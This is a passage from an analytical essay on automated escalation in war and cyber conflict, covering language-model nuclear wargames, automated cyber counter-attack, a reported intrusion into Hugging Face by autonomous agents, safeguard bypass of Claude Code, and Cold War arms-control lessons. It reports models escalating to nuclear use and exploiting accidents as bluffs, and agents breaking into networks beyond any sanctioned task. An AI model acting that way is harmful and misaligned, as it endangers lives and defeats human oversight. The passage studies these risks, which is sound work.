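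The exchanges could also undo some of the damage. After the market closed, they agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2.40 p.m. The main indices ended the day only about 3 per cent down. The damage from a missile strike cannot be reversed in this way, and a government whose ship has been sunk may want revenge even if it accepts that the strike was a machine's error.

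Traders also had a common interest in stopping, since almost all of them needed a working market the next morning. In a battle, a pause could let the losing side reload or escape, so the winning side would have a reason to refuse it. Even if both sides wanted to stop, whichever resumed firing first would have an advantage. The flash crash is good evidence that automated systems can interact badly without any of them malfunctioning, but much weaker evidence that fighting would subside as quickly, because almost everything that ended the crash is missing in war.

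### RAND's wargame

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied the military version of the problem in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020). Its researchers ran a wargame about a future confrontation in East Asia, with China on one side and the United States and its allies on the other. People played the governments, which had large numbers of autonomous weapons and could choose how much control to give them.

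Some players switched their weapons to more autonomous modes to show how determined they were, not just to save time. This is close to Schelling's driver throwing away the steering wheel, and it suggests that a government might automate in a crisis even if its officers had plenty of time to decide. The speed of the machines also led to unintended escalation when weapons in autonomous mode used force in a situation their owners had not foreseen. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wanted to calm things down.

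This was a single exploratory game with imaginary weapons. The people running it had to decide how the machines would react, so the accidental escalation partly reflects their assumptions about automation. The players' choice of settings is better evidence because real people made it, though they knew that nobody would die. RAND also did not rerun the crisis with slower weapons, which would have helped show whether speed caused the escalation.

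### Simulations with language models

Researchers have since replaced the human players with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented countries and had them interact over several simulated days. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern. Some built up their arms in response to each other, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons.

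Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. These results are now mostly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models several times. Even at the time, they were evidence only of how models behaved when asked to play a leader, a role no government had given to a model.

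The most detailed simulation so far is in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne of King's College London set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

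On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intended action and separately chose its actual one. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's choice before making its own. Payne gave each option a number, up to 1,000 for full nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions in words.

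Each nuclear-level action in the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, which replaced it with an action one to three steps more severe. The side that had the accident knew about it, but its opponent saw only the more severe action. The table shows how often each model won and how far it escalated. The win figures exclude games a model played against itself, while the last three rows count those games once for each side.

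| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 9 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Reached full strategic nuclear war | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14, both after accidents |

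### What the deadlines did

Twelve of Payne's games had a deadline, a turn on which the game would end and the side that was ahead would win. The deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play the most. It was usually restrained in games without a deadline, and lost all of those it played against another model. Deadlines raised the median of its highest moves from 175, which Payne calls nuclear posturing, to 900, which is above the level of a strategic nuclear threat.

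In one game due to end on turn 20, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns. Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would avoid nuclear weapons and launch a large conventional attack on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose a broad nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into full nuclear war. A safety assessment based on the first 18 turns would have been badly wrong.

The evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that deadlines caused the change. Against Claude, GPT-5.2 lost all three games without a deadline and won all three with one, a split that would happen by chance one time in 20 if deadlines made no difference. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, including a regime fighting for survival and a state afraid of a first strike. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, but he thinks the deadline matters more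 because each model behaved consistently across scenarios.

Even if he is right, the deadline in this game did not give the models less time to think. They could reason at the same length on turn 19 as on turn 1, and the only difference was that the score was about to become final. A losing player has good reason to gamble on the last turn of almost any game, because nobody can punish it afterwards. A real crisis has no last turn of this kind. We may still learn something from the result about governments that think they are running out of time to avoid defeat, but very little about an officer with 15 seconds to judge a radar track.

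### Threats, accidents and nuclear use

Nuclear threats seldom made the other side back down. Opponents moved to a less severe option after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of those that reached the level of tactical nuclear use. The other 75 per cent include cases in which the opponent neither escalated nor backed down. In Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment, by contrast, an explicitly nuclear threat made the British MPs more willing to back down. The two results aren't directly comparable, partly because the MPs faced one threat on paper, while the models were often already deep in a nuclear crisis.

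Payne argues that conflict can speed up when each side finds the other's threats credible. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, and they reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and finished by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, but they played for 40 turns and neither went beyond nuclear signalling. High credibility accompanied rapid escalation in only one of these two games, so what a player is credibly committed to doing seems to matter more than credibility itself.

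Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games, mostly because of the rules. The average game had about 13 nuclear-level actions, each with a 10 per cent risk of an accident, so about three-quarters of games would be expected to have at least one. The models' responses to accidents are more informative. Several tried to exploit them, reasoning that the opponent would now think them reckless and might give way. The opponent could not tell that it was reacting to a mistake. A human government might try the same bluff, but it could also phone the other side and explain, as leaders have done in real crises.

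Payne writes in the main text that both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars came from accidents after it had chosen a less severe action, but some of his footnotes describe them as the model's own choices. If the main text is right, only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, and it did so once.

The most alarming figure, tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, may be too high. Payne counts any move scored at 450 or more as tactical nuclear use, and a strategic nuclear *threat* scores 850, so a model that only threatened would seem to count as having used nuclear weapons. In one game Claude chose that threat as a way of "staying below actual nuclear use". Many of the models clearly did use nuclear weapons, but the paper's counts don't separate them from those that went straight to a threat.

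### A game that rewards escalation

Payne's models never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, from a small concession to surrender. He finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made models able to escalate but not to concede. The scoring is a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game outright. Conceding could avoid war, but it would usually lose territory, and the rules did not reward a peaceful draw.

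A nuclear attack could also win the game. Two games ended exactly at the deadline with a knockout nuclear strike, and because play stopped there, the loser could not use its surviving missiles for a second strike. A person playing to win might well have launched too. The prompts also pushed towards confrontation. Some included the warning that the model's opportunity "may not come again", and one leader's profile listed unpredictability and a high tolerance for risk.

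Payne has a reasonable answer to part of this criticism. The three models got the same rules and each played both countries, yet they acted very differently, so the rules can't fully explain their behaviour. But the rules could still explain why the average level of violence was so high. Human players in the same game would have been a useful comparison.

### The 2026 benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models single questions instead of having them play each other. International-relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the answers, and collected about 380,000 responses.

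In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons, at 1.9 per cent, and also the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58 per cent.

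These rates look much lower than Payne's, but his models made many decisions in each game. If two players each independently used nuclear weapons in 1.9 per cent of their decisions, the chance of at least one use in an average game of 16 turns would be 45 per cent. Repetition could explain much of the difference. The rest could come from the scoring, the different models or one side's escalation provoking the other's. Only the last would be evidence about interaction, and neither study can isolate it.

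Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on about a third of them, at least two of the five differed from the most common answer. This inconsistency is a problem for Payne's study, in which each combination of players and scenario seems to have been played only once. It would also be a problem for a military, because an officer who tested a system by asking each question once could approve it and then get a different recommendation in a crisis.

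Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, even though the scenarios were otherwise identical. This may reflect sensible knowledge of North Korea's military position or a stereotype, and the researchers say they can't tell which from their design. The sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made nuclear choices more common for three of the models, so the sensitivity to pressure that Payne saw in GPT-5.2 is not universal. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. If the language of a prompt can change the answer that much, a nuclear-use rate from one set of prompts is weak evidence of how the same model would behave inside a real military system.

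### Speed and supervision

Neither of these language-model studies tests the central claim about reaction speed. In Payne's study both sides move simultaneously, so neither can be faster, and the benchmark has no opponent. Nor could a person approve or stop the model's choice in either study. The studies measure how willing models are to escalate without human supervision, which matters if a government ever allows that, but the race in reaction speed concerns what happens when a government has to choose between supervising its systems and reacting fast enough.

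A better experiment would run the same crisis between the same two models many times, changing one thing at a time. In some games, one side could act twice for every move the other made. In others, a person would have to approve each strike within either 10 seconds or 10 minutes. If the longer approval time cut the share of games that ended in a major strike from 50 to 30 per cent, researchers would need about 90 games of each kind for a good chance of detecting the difference. Payne ran 21 in total. Computers could play the unsupervised games cheaply, but the supervised ones would need officers willing to sit through hundreds of crises, who would know after the first few that the crises were not real.

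## Automated defence and counter-attack in computer networks

Automated defences in computer networks already face automated attacks every day. Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, writes in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* that a new, empty server would probably get hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts a day. At 300,000 a day, three or four would arrive every second, so nobody could approve a response to each one. People can still decide how far an automated defence may go beyond blocking attacks.

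### Four ways to respond

A defender can block an attack, isolate one of its own machines, disrupt the systems the attacker is using, or hit back by damaging something the attacker values. The consequences of a mistake are different in each case.

| Response | If the alarm is false | If the attack is real but someone else sent it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking traffic or a file | A legitimate message or customer doesn't get through | No extra harm |
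| Isolating a machine or account | An employee can't work until someone reconnects it | No extra harm |
| Disrupting the attacker's systems | A harmless computer stops working | An innocent owner, perhaps abroad, loses a computer |
| Hitting back | The defender has started a fight | A third party suffers an attack and may retaliate |

Blocking and isolating affect only the defender's own network, so the attacker's identity hardly matters. It matters much more for responses that reach into someone else's network. Suppose a system raises 1,000 alarms, of which 990 are real attacks, and correctly identifies the source of 90 per cent of those. If it only blocks, it makes 10 mistakes, all of them false alarms. If it hits back every time, it strikes the wrong party 109 times, because it also misidentifies the source of 99 real attacks.

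The rates are illustrative, but attackers do work through other people's computers. The criminal network Emotet had infected 1.6 million systems by the time an international operation took it down in January 2021, and it sent malicious emails from its victims' accounts. An automated counter-attack on the senders would have hit people Emotet had already harmed.

The line between defence and attack is as unclear for disruption as it is for naval defences that fire at the launching ship. A company that disables a foreign server while under attack may call this defence, but the server's owner will see it as a break-in from abroad.

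### MonsterMind and the forged origin

In August 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, told *Wired* about a programme called MonsterMind. According to the passage Schneier quotes in *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (2014), the software would watch for traffic patterns that suggested a foreign attack and block the attack from entering the country. Programs like that had existed for decades, but MonsterMind would also "automatically fire back, with no human involvement".

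Snowden objected that attackers can forge where an attack comes from. The Register's *Snowden on NSA's MonsterMind TERROR* (2014) quotes his example, in which someone in China makes an attack look Russian and "we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital".

In that example, the American system correctly blocks a real attack, and blocking it harms nobody. The system then strikes a hospital that had nothing to do with the attack. If Russian investigators correctly trace the damage to the United States, they may still never learn about the forged message that set it off. The person in China acts only in the first step. If Russia had also automated its retaliation, the United States would be under a genuine Russian attack before anyone in either government had looked at the evidence.

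Even if the system named the right country 99.9 per cent of the time on ordinary traffic, that record would offer little protection against deliberate deception. An attacker who worked out how to cause one of the remaining errors could do so on purpose, and could wait until the country under attack and the country wrongly blamed were already close to war.

The evidence that MonsterMind existed in this form is thin. In *Wired*, Zetter (2014) called the details scant and said that the system "could be used" for retaliatory strikes, a weaker claim than that it would strike back by itself. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report details NSA plans for cyberwarfare tool* repeats *Wired*'s description of the programme as "in the works". Snowden is the original source for all of these accounts. The reports support only the claim that one agency was working on MonsterMind, though Hendrycks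 and his co-authors treated it as a sign that governments are willing to let computers retaliate.

### How fast are the attacks?

Defenders say they need more automation because attackers have sped up. The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. According to CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*, the average for criminals fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds.

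The same subtraction gives the decision time here. If a company needs five minutes to detect an average intruder and ten more to cut off the machine, its staff have 14 minutes to decide whether the alarm is real. They have no time to decide against the fastest intruder, but few attacks are that fast. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers confused the speed of one record-breaking attack with how often attacks happen when he told reporters that defenders face a potential breach "every 30 seconds".

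Paul Nguyen, co-founder of the security company Permiso, told CRN that if attackers automate their attacks, defenders must be able to automate their responses. Most of the people CRN interviewed sell security products. Nguyen said companies have held back from automating because employees worry about being fired if they wrongly take down the chief executive's email. Gonen Fink of Palo Alto Networks suggested fully automating the response to known threats and leaving people to examine new ones.

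Hutchins thinks this pressure is mostly marketing. In 2003 a program called SQL Slammer, which used no AI, doubled its number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds. He thinks "machine speed" refers to one stage of a small class of attacks, after the break-in, when ransomware gangs and state spies still do much of the work by hand. CrowdStrike's breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and he sees little evidence that AI caused the later falls.

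Hutchins also argues that faster detection may not help. An intruder who needs 29 minutes will get away from an organisation that takes 30 to contain him, even if an AI system spots him within a millisecond. Hutchins would rather secure the network beforehand, so that an intruder finds nothing useful to steal however fast he moves.

Even so, he wants more automation for alarms that are almost never false. In those cases, software would immediately cut off the machine and lock the user's account. "You can always reconnect an endpoint," he writes, meaning a single computer, but "you can't un-ransom a network." Most security products can already do this without AI.

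Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop wastes two hours of someone's work, while failing to isolate a compromised one loses the company 20,000 hours. Automatic isolation is then worthwhile if more than about one alarm in 10,000 is real. If the machine monitors patients in intensive care, applying the same rule could kill someone. An attacker may also set off alarms deliberately. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021) describes a security company accused in 2015 of uploading fake samples to a shared database so that its competitors' products would flag legitimate files as malicious.

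### Attacks that mostly run themselves

Attackers have reasons to automate besides responding to automated defences. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the invasion. Russia had used up its prepared technical resources, and skilled operators were scarce. AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal, could do some of the operators' work. Richardson's equations represent this kind of incentive as a constant term, which does not depend on the opponent's actions.

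In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign against about 30 targets around the world. The company judged that a Chinese state-sponsored group had got past the safeguards on its programming tool, Claude Code, and automated 80 to 90 per cent of the operation. People may still have made many of the important decisions, since choosing the targets and approving the riskiest steps can be a very small share of the work. The campaign was also spying, which governments tolerate more readily than sabotage.

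The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has published a report on a possible next step, which it calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents. Such an agent would carry out a whole operation by itself, at a level that now requires tens of experienced hackers, several months and at least a million dollars. Writing in Just Security, the researchers say that these agents could be technically feasible before the end of the decade if current trends continue, though they acknowledge the limits of such projections.

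The security firm Irregular found that leading models scored close to zero on expert-level attack challenges until mid-2025, then reached 60 per cent by late autumn. Hutchins points to a less impressive result from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over an entire simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and the network had no active defences. He puts the cost of each success at roughly $8,000 to $42,000, enough to hire several human hackers.

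The model made only ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The Institute also found that the model did better when allowed to process more text, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off at the test's limit. Results like this date quickly, and newer models have followed. Hutchins's point about criminals is stronger because it doesn't depend on what the best model can do. Criminals already often succeed with cheaper tools, so they have little reason to switch.

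### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an autonomous system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its own AI helped detect the intrusion. A language model was sorting security alerts to separate real threats from noise, and it picked out the pattern that exposed the attack. The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face says the agents reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days.

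Hugging Face had first tried leading commercial models for this, but their safety filters rejected the material because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. The filters were meant to slow attackers, but they delayed the defenders and did not restrict the attacker's agents. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against such safeguards.

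When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it didn't know who was behind the intrusion or which model the agents used. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that about ten days after the attack, OpenAI confirmed that models it was testing had carried it out. An automatic strike-back system would have had to choose a target before Hugging Face knew who was responsible. If it had wrongly targeted a foreign government, it could have started an international incident over a test run by an American company.

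The case also supports Hutchins's point about containment. According to the *Journal*'s report, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, so people and procedures took far longer than the AI did. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. It also closed the weaknesses, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, all within its own systems.

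### Why defenders might break in first

An automated defence could worsen relations between rivals even if it never acted outside its owner's network. Hoffman, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how this might happen with machine-learning defences, which learn from examples what malicious software or abnormal traffic looks like. He presents this as a speculative worst case, in which such defences eventually work well on a large scale but the weaknesses researchers have found in them persist.

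1. The weaknesses come from what the model has learned, so engineers can't patch them as they would an ordinary bug. They have to retrain the model, and retraining that fixes one weakness may create another. One team of researchers defeated 13 protective methods that had previously seemed to work.
2. An attacker is more likely to find a weakness if it knows how the model works and what data it learned from. If the model protects a secret military network, the best way to find out may be to break in early, perhaps while engineers are still building it.
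3. The defender can't prepare the model for every possible attack, so it wants to know which one its rival is planning. It may have to break into the rival's network to find out.
4. Both sides therefore intrude long before any fight.
5. A government that discovers an intruder can't easily tell whether the purpose was spying, self-protection or sabotage. Even an intruder who came only to protect itself may have learned enough to defeat the defence. The government responds with more intrusions of its own, which look just as threatening to its rival.

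This is the security dilemma in the conditions Jervis thought most dangerous, where rivals can't tell defence from attack. A crisis would make it worse, because officials might discover a months-old intrusion and mistake it for the start of an attack. They might also fear that an attack they had prepared against one version of a rival's defence would stop working once the defensive model learned something new. Both governments would then have a reason to act quickly, even if neither had authorised a machine to counter-attack.

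The experiments Hoffman cites support some of these steps better than others. Researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber got Cylance's leading antivirus product to classify 84 per cent of 384 malicious files as harmless. Cylance disputed how general the flaw was and said it had quickly fixed the problem. The case shows that a learned defence can have a serious weakness, but the researchers found this one from public information, without breaking into any system. Hoffman argues that a military rival's model would be much less exposed than a commercial product.

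Attackers who lack inside knowledge can also succeed through persistence. Sven Krasser, CrowdStrike's chief scientist, has pointed out that if a system catches 99 per cent of attacks, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts gets through is above 99 per cent. That holds only if each attempt has an independent chance of success and the defender doesn't react to the first few hundred. A rival can also study a downloadable model, like the one Hugging Face used, on its own computers, although it would still have to break in to learn how the defender had set the model up.

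Hoffman also considers how the incentives would change if the technology turned out differently.

| Learning-based defences | Attacker's reason to intrude early | Defender's reason to intrude early |
|---|---|---|
| Work well but keep their weaknesses | To find or create a weakness | To learn which attack to prepare for |
| Become reliable | Stronger, because sabotage during development may be the only way in | Mostly disappears |
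| Remain easy to defeat | No stronger than today | Stronger, because the defence is fragile |

In every row of the table, somebody has a reason to intrude, which makes the theory hard to test. States were breaking into each other's networks long before they used machine learning for defence, so a general rise in intrusions would be weak evidence for it. A rise in intrusions aimed at the training data and developers of defensive models would be stronger evidence.

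Hoffman's paper also describes how automated defence can lead directly to automated attack. A tool that keeps contacting its operators may be detected, so an attacker facing good detection software has a reason to make the tool autonomous. Drone makers in Ukraine similarly added autonomy when jamming cut the pilot's radio link. An autonomous tool is also more likely to spread beyond its target. According to Just Security, Google's threat researchers have already found early versions of malware that uses AI in this way, but attackers may have made it autonomous for reasons other than avoiding detection, such as saving labour.

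### Will attack or defence gain?

If defence gains the advantage, governments will have less need to react quickly. Attackers have usually found software flaws faster than defenders have fixed them, and the article in Just Security warns that autonomous agents could widen this gap. The article leaves open which side will gain the advantage. Its main concern is for small utilities, hospitals and volunteers who maintain widely used software, because they have little time to adopt new tools. The volunteers behind one such program, cURL, stopped paying people to report flaws after a flood of poor AI-generated reports.

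Hutchins adds that a defensive agent has the harder job. An attacking agent can usually tell whether a step has worked, while a defending agent has to search far more data, work out where the intruder is and what he has taken, and avoid shutting down the business by mistake.

Defenders have lasting advantages too. They own the network, so they can rearrange it, plant decoys and practise. They can also share what they learn, as US Cyber Command does when it publishes information about malware found on rivals' systems. One such warning can protect thousands of companies. The security expert Bruce Schneier compared machine-learning security to the cryptography of the 1990s, when researchers broke new methods soon after publication. Cryptography later became one of the strongest parts of computer security, and learned defences might improve in the same way. Nicholas Carlini, who specialises in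 breaking learned defences, thought in 2019 that the cryptography of the 1920s was a better comparison, and that the improvement could take a very long time.

### Why cyber operations have rarely escalated

Decades of hacking between hostile states have seldom led to a forceful response. Hoffman acknowledges this, although it counts against his worst case. Some scholars think cyber operations can even calm a dispute, because they let a government respond to a provocation without killing anyone. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis are less confident, arguing that the competition has intensified for three decades and that whatever has contained it so far may not do so in a crisis.

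Human control may partly explain the restraint. According to an article in Just Security, people have carefully limited these operations and could pause, redirect or abort them. If that is why operations have stayed contained, the record is good evidence about hacking by people but much weaker evidence about hacking by agents.

Delay may also have helped keep cyber conflict limited. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, whom Hoffman cites, argue that cyber-attacks are a poor tool for escalation because a state needs time to develop one. A victim therefore has days or weeks to find out who was responsible. A system like MonsterMind would need attacks prepared in advance, and it would launch them before anyone had checked the source. Automatic retaliation could remove two of the restraints on cyber conflict.

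### Which steps are machines taking over?

American policy now encourages the use of automation for more than blocking attacks. In *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (March 2026), the White House promises to adopt AI agents that "securely scale network defense and disruption". It wants to defeat adversaries before they enter American networks, and it will not confine its responses to cyberspace. A mistake about who launched an attack could therefore lead to sanctions or military action as well as another hack.

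The administration also promises incentives for private companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) compares this to "hack-back", a long-debated proposal to let companies break into their attackers' systems. It lists questions that remained unsettled, including how the government would vet the companies, who would approve the targets and who would be liable for damage. Allowing more companies to disrupt foreign networks creates more chances to target the wrong network, and a foreign government may not distinguish between an American company and the American state.

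The strategy does not mention automatic retaliation or specify when a person must approve an operation. It is a short statement of aims, and the administration had not published the accompanying action plan when the Congressional Research Service wrote about the strategy five days later. "Disruption" could mean software that disables a criminal's server by itself, or agents that prepare the operation for an officer to approve. The Just Security article recommends that senior officials authorise any high-risk attack that uses highly autonomous agents, after a written risk assessment. Even then, an official who approved a months-long operation on its first day would have left most of the later decisions to the agents.

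Machines have blocked attacks for decades. They can already isolate computers when an alarm is clear enough, and both Hutchins and the companies he criticises want them to do so more often. Agents now carry out much of the work in some intrusions. The United States wants to use them for disruption too, but has not said publicly how much they may decide. The main public evidence of automated counter-attack is still Snowden's account of an unfinished programme. A government that had built such a system might well keep it secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter.

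## Agreements and technical limits that could slow the race

A government that keeps people in charge of its defences gives up some speed, and it will be reluctant to do so if its rival could secretly let machines decide. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in the Cold War and still reached agreements, though none of those agreements had to limit software.

### Three Cold War agreements

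During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct hotline, which opened that August. It used teleprinters because written messages were less likely to be misunderstood than a hurried conversation through interpreters. When Israel attacked the USS *Liberty* during the Six-Day War of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. The hotline placed no limits on either side, so it required no verification.

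By the late 1960s American and Soviet warships were shadowing each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required crews to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their manoeuvres, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at its ships. It set no limits on ships or weapons. It needed no inspectors, because captains could see whether a launcher was pointing at their ship. The two navies reported breaches to each other and met every year to discuss them. Dangerous encounters became less common, though in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

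The ABM Treaty, signed a day later, was more ambitious. It allowed each country two missile defence sites with up to 100 interceptors each, which a 1974 protocol cut to one site. It banned defences at sea, in the air, in space and on mobile launchers. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards, which made them less useful for guiding interceptors. The treaty also banned automatic reloading of launchers, which limited automation, but only of a mechanical kind.

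Each side used its own satellites and other sensors to check the other's compliance, and both promised not to interfere with the other's sensors. In 1983, American satellites spotted a huge radar still under construction near Krasnoyarsk, far inside Siberia. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking spacecraft and did not admit until 1989 that it broke the treaty. It then agreed to dismantle the radar.

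The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended because the United States withdrew, not because either side cheated. Either country could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, and President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001. He argued that the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. A limit between two rivals can therefore fail because one of them is worried about somebody else. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, which had not yet entered into force and would have removed multiple warheads from land-based missiles.

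### What carries over to software

The ABM Treaty was easier to verify because large radars take years to build. If a radar takes five years and a rival spots it after two, the rival has three years to protest or build something in response. Software can remove that margin. If an officer can take one minute to switch a missile battery from requiring human permission to firing automatically, a satellite directly overhead will not detect the change, and the rival will have no time to respond even if a spy reports it.

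Limits like those in the ABM Treaty could still work where automation needs distinctive hardware. A country would struggle to hide hundreds of space-based interceptors, for example. Such limits would not work for drones or naval guns that can operate with or without a person's approval.

A hotline would work as well for accidents involving software as it did for the *Liberty*, as long as people can write and translate messages fast enough to keep up with the crisis. It could not stop a 40-second exchange of fire between two automated ships, but it might stop their governments from ordering further attacks.

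Rules of conduct also work well for uncrewed ships. If two navies agreed to keep such ships at least a mile from each other's warships, anyone with a radar could check whether they complied. Annual meetings to discuss incidents would be harder. A captain can explain why he turned towards another ship, but a navy may need weeks to work out why its software did, and it may not want to share the records with a rival.

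### What nuclear states have promised

The broadest commitment to human control of nuclear weapons is the American "human in the loop" pledge of 2022, which covers even the actions that inform a president's decision to use them. France and Britain made similar commitments that year. The wording seems to require that a person stay involved in assessing an attack warning, but it does not keep AI out of warning systems. Chris McGuire, who suggested such a commitment while working at the White House in 2021, told ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found the idea odd and asked why anyone would let AI make the decision. The pledge is therefore weak evidence that the United States would give up automation it wanted, since its own officials did not want to automate this decision.

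In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement did not mention the information used to make that decision. Pranay Vaddi, who had been the senior arms control official on Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call the statement an agreement. He still considered it a success to get the same sentence into both governments' accounts of the meeting.

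Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea were not part of either statement. India has since taken a similar position. Its delegate told a United Nations meeting in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly went further than the Biden–Xi statement by demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026), passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea were among the nine opponents, according to the United Nations record. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*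 (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

Several nuclear states had already promised not to let machines launch their missiles, so these votes don't show that nuclear states want this. The resolution covers entire command systems, where these states may want to use AI heavily. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command called AI "integral" to the command's mission because it helps interpret large amounts of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). That use is compatible with the 2022 and 2024 statements. General Assembly resolutions are also not legally binding.

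A binding nuclear treaty looks unlikely. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in early 2026. On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen and promised to discuss nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Vladimir Putin said the declaration would not force any country to comply.

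### Rules for other weapons

US law barely addresses machine retaliation. In a defence act passed in December 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that a person must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. The clause does not apply to conventional or cyber retaliation. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to protect human judgement and accountability in the armed forces more generally, but Congress had passed neither by late November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

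The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define an appropriate level or require a person to approve each shot. A defence secretary can also change the directive without asking Congress.

The UN's talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Opposition from the United States and Russia weakened the agreement, which left open whether the rules would be legally binding, according to CNA's article of the same title (2026). Both countries had also opposed a broader UN resolution on military AI in 2025, which passed in committee by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions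 on Military Use of AI*. The two countries are among those whose agreement would matter most.

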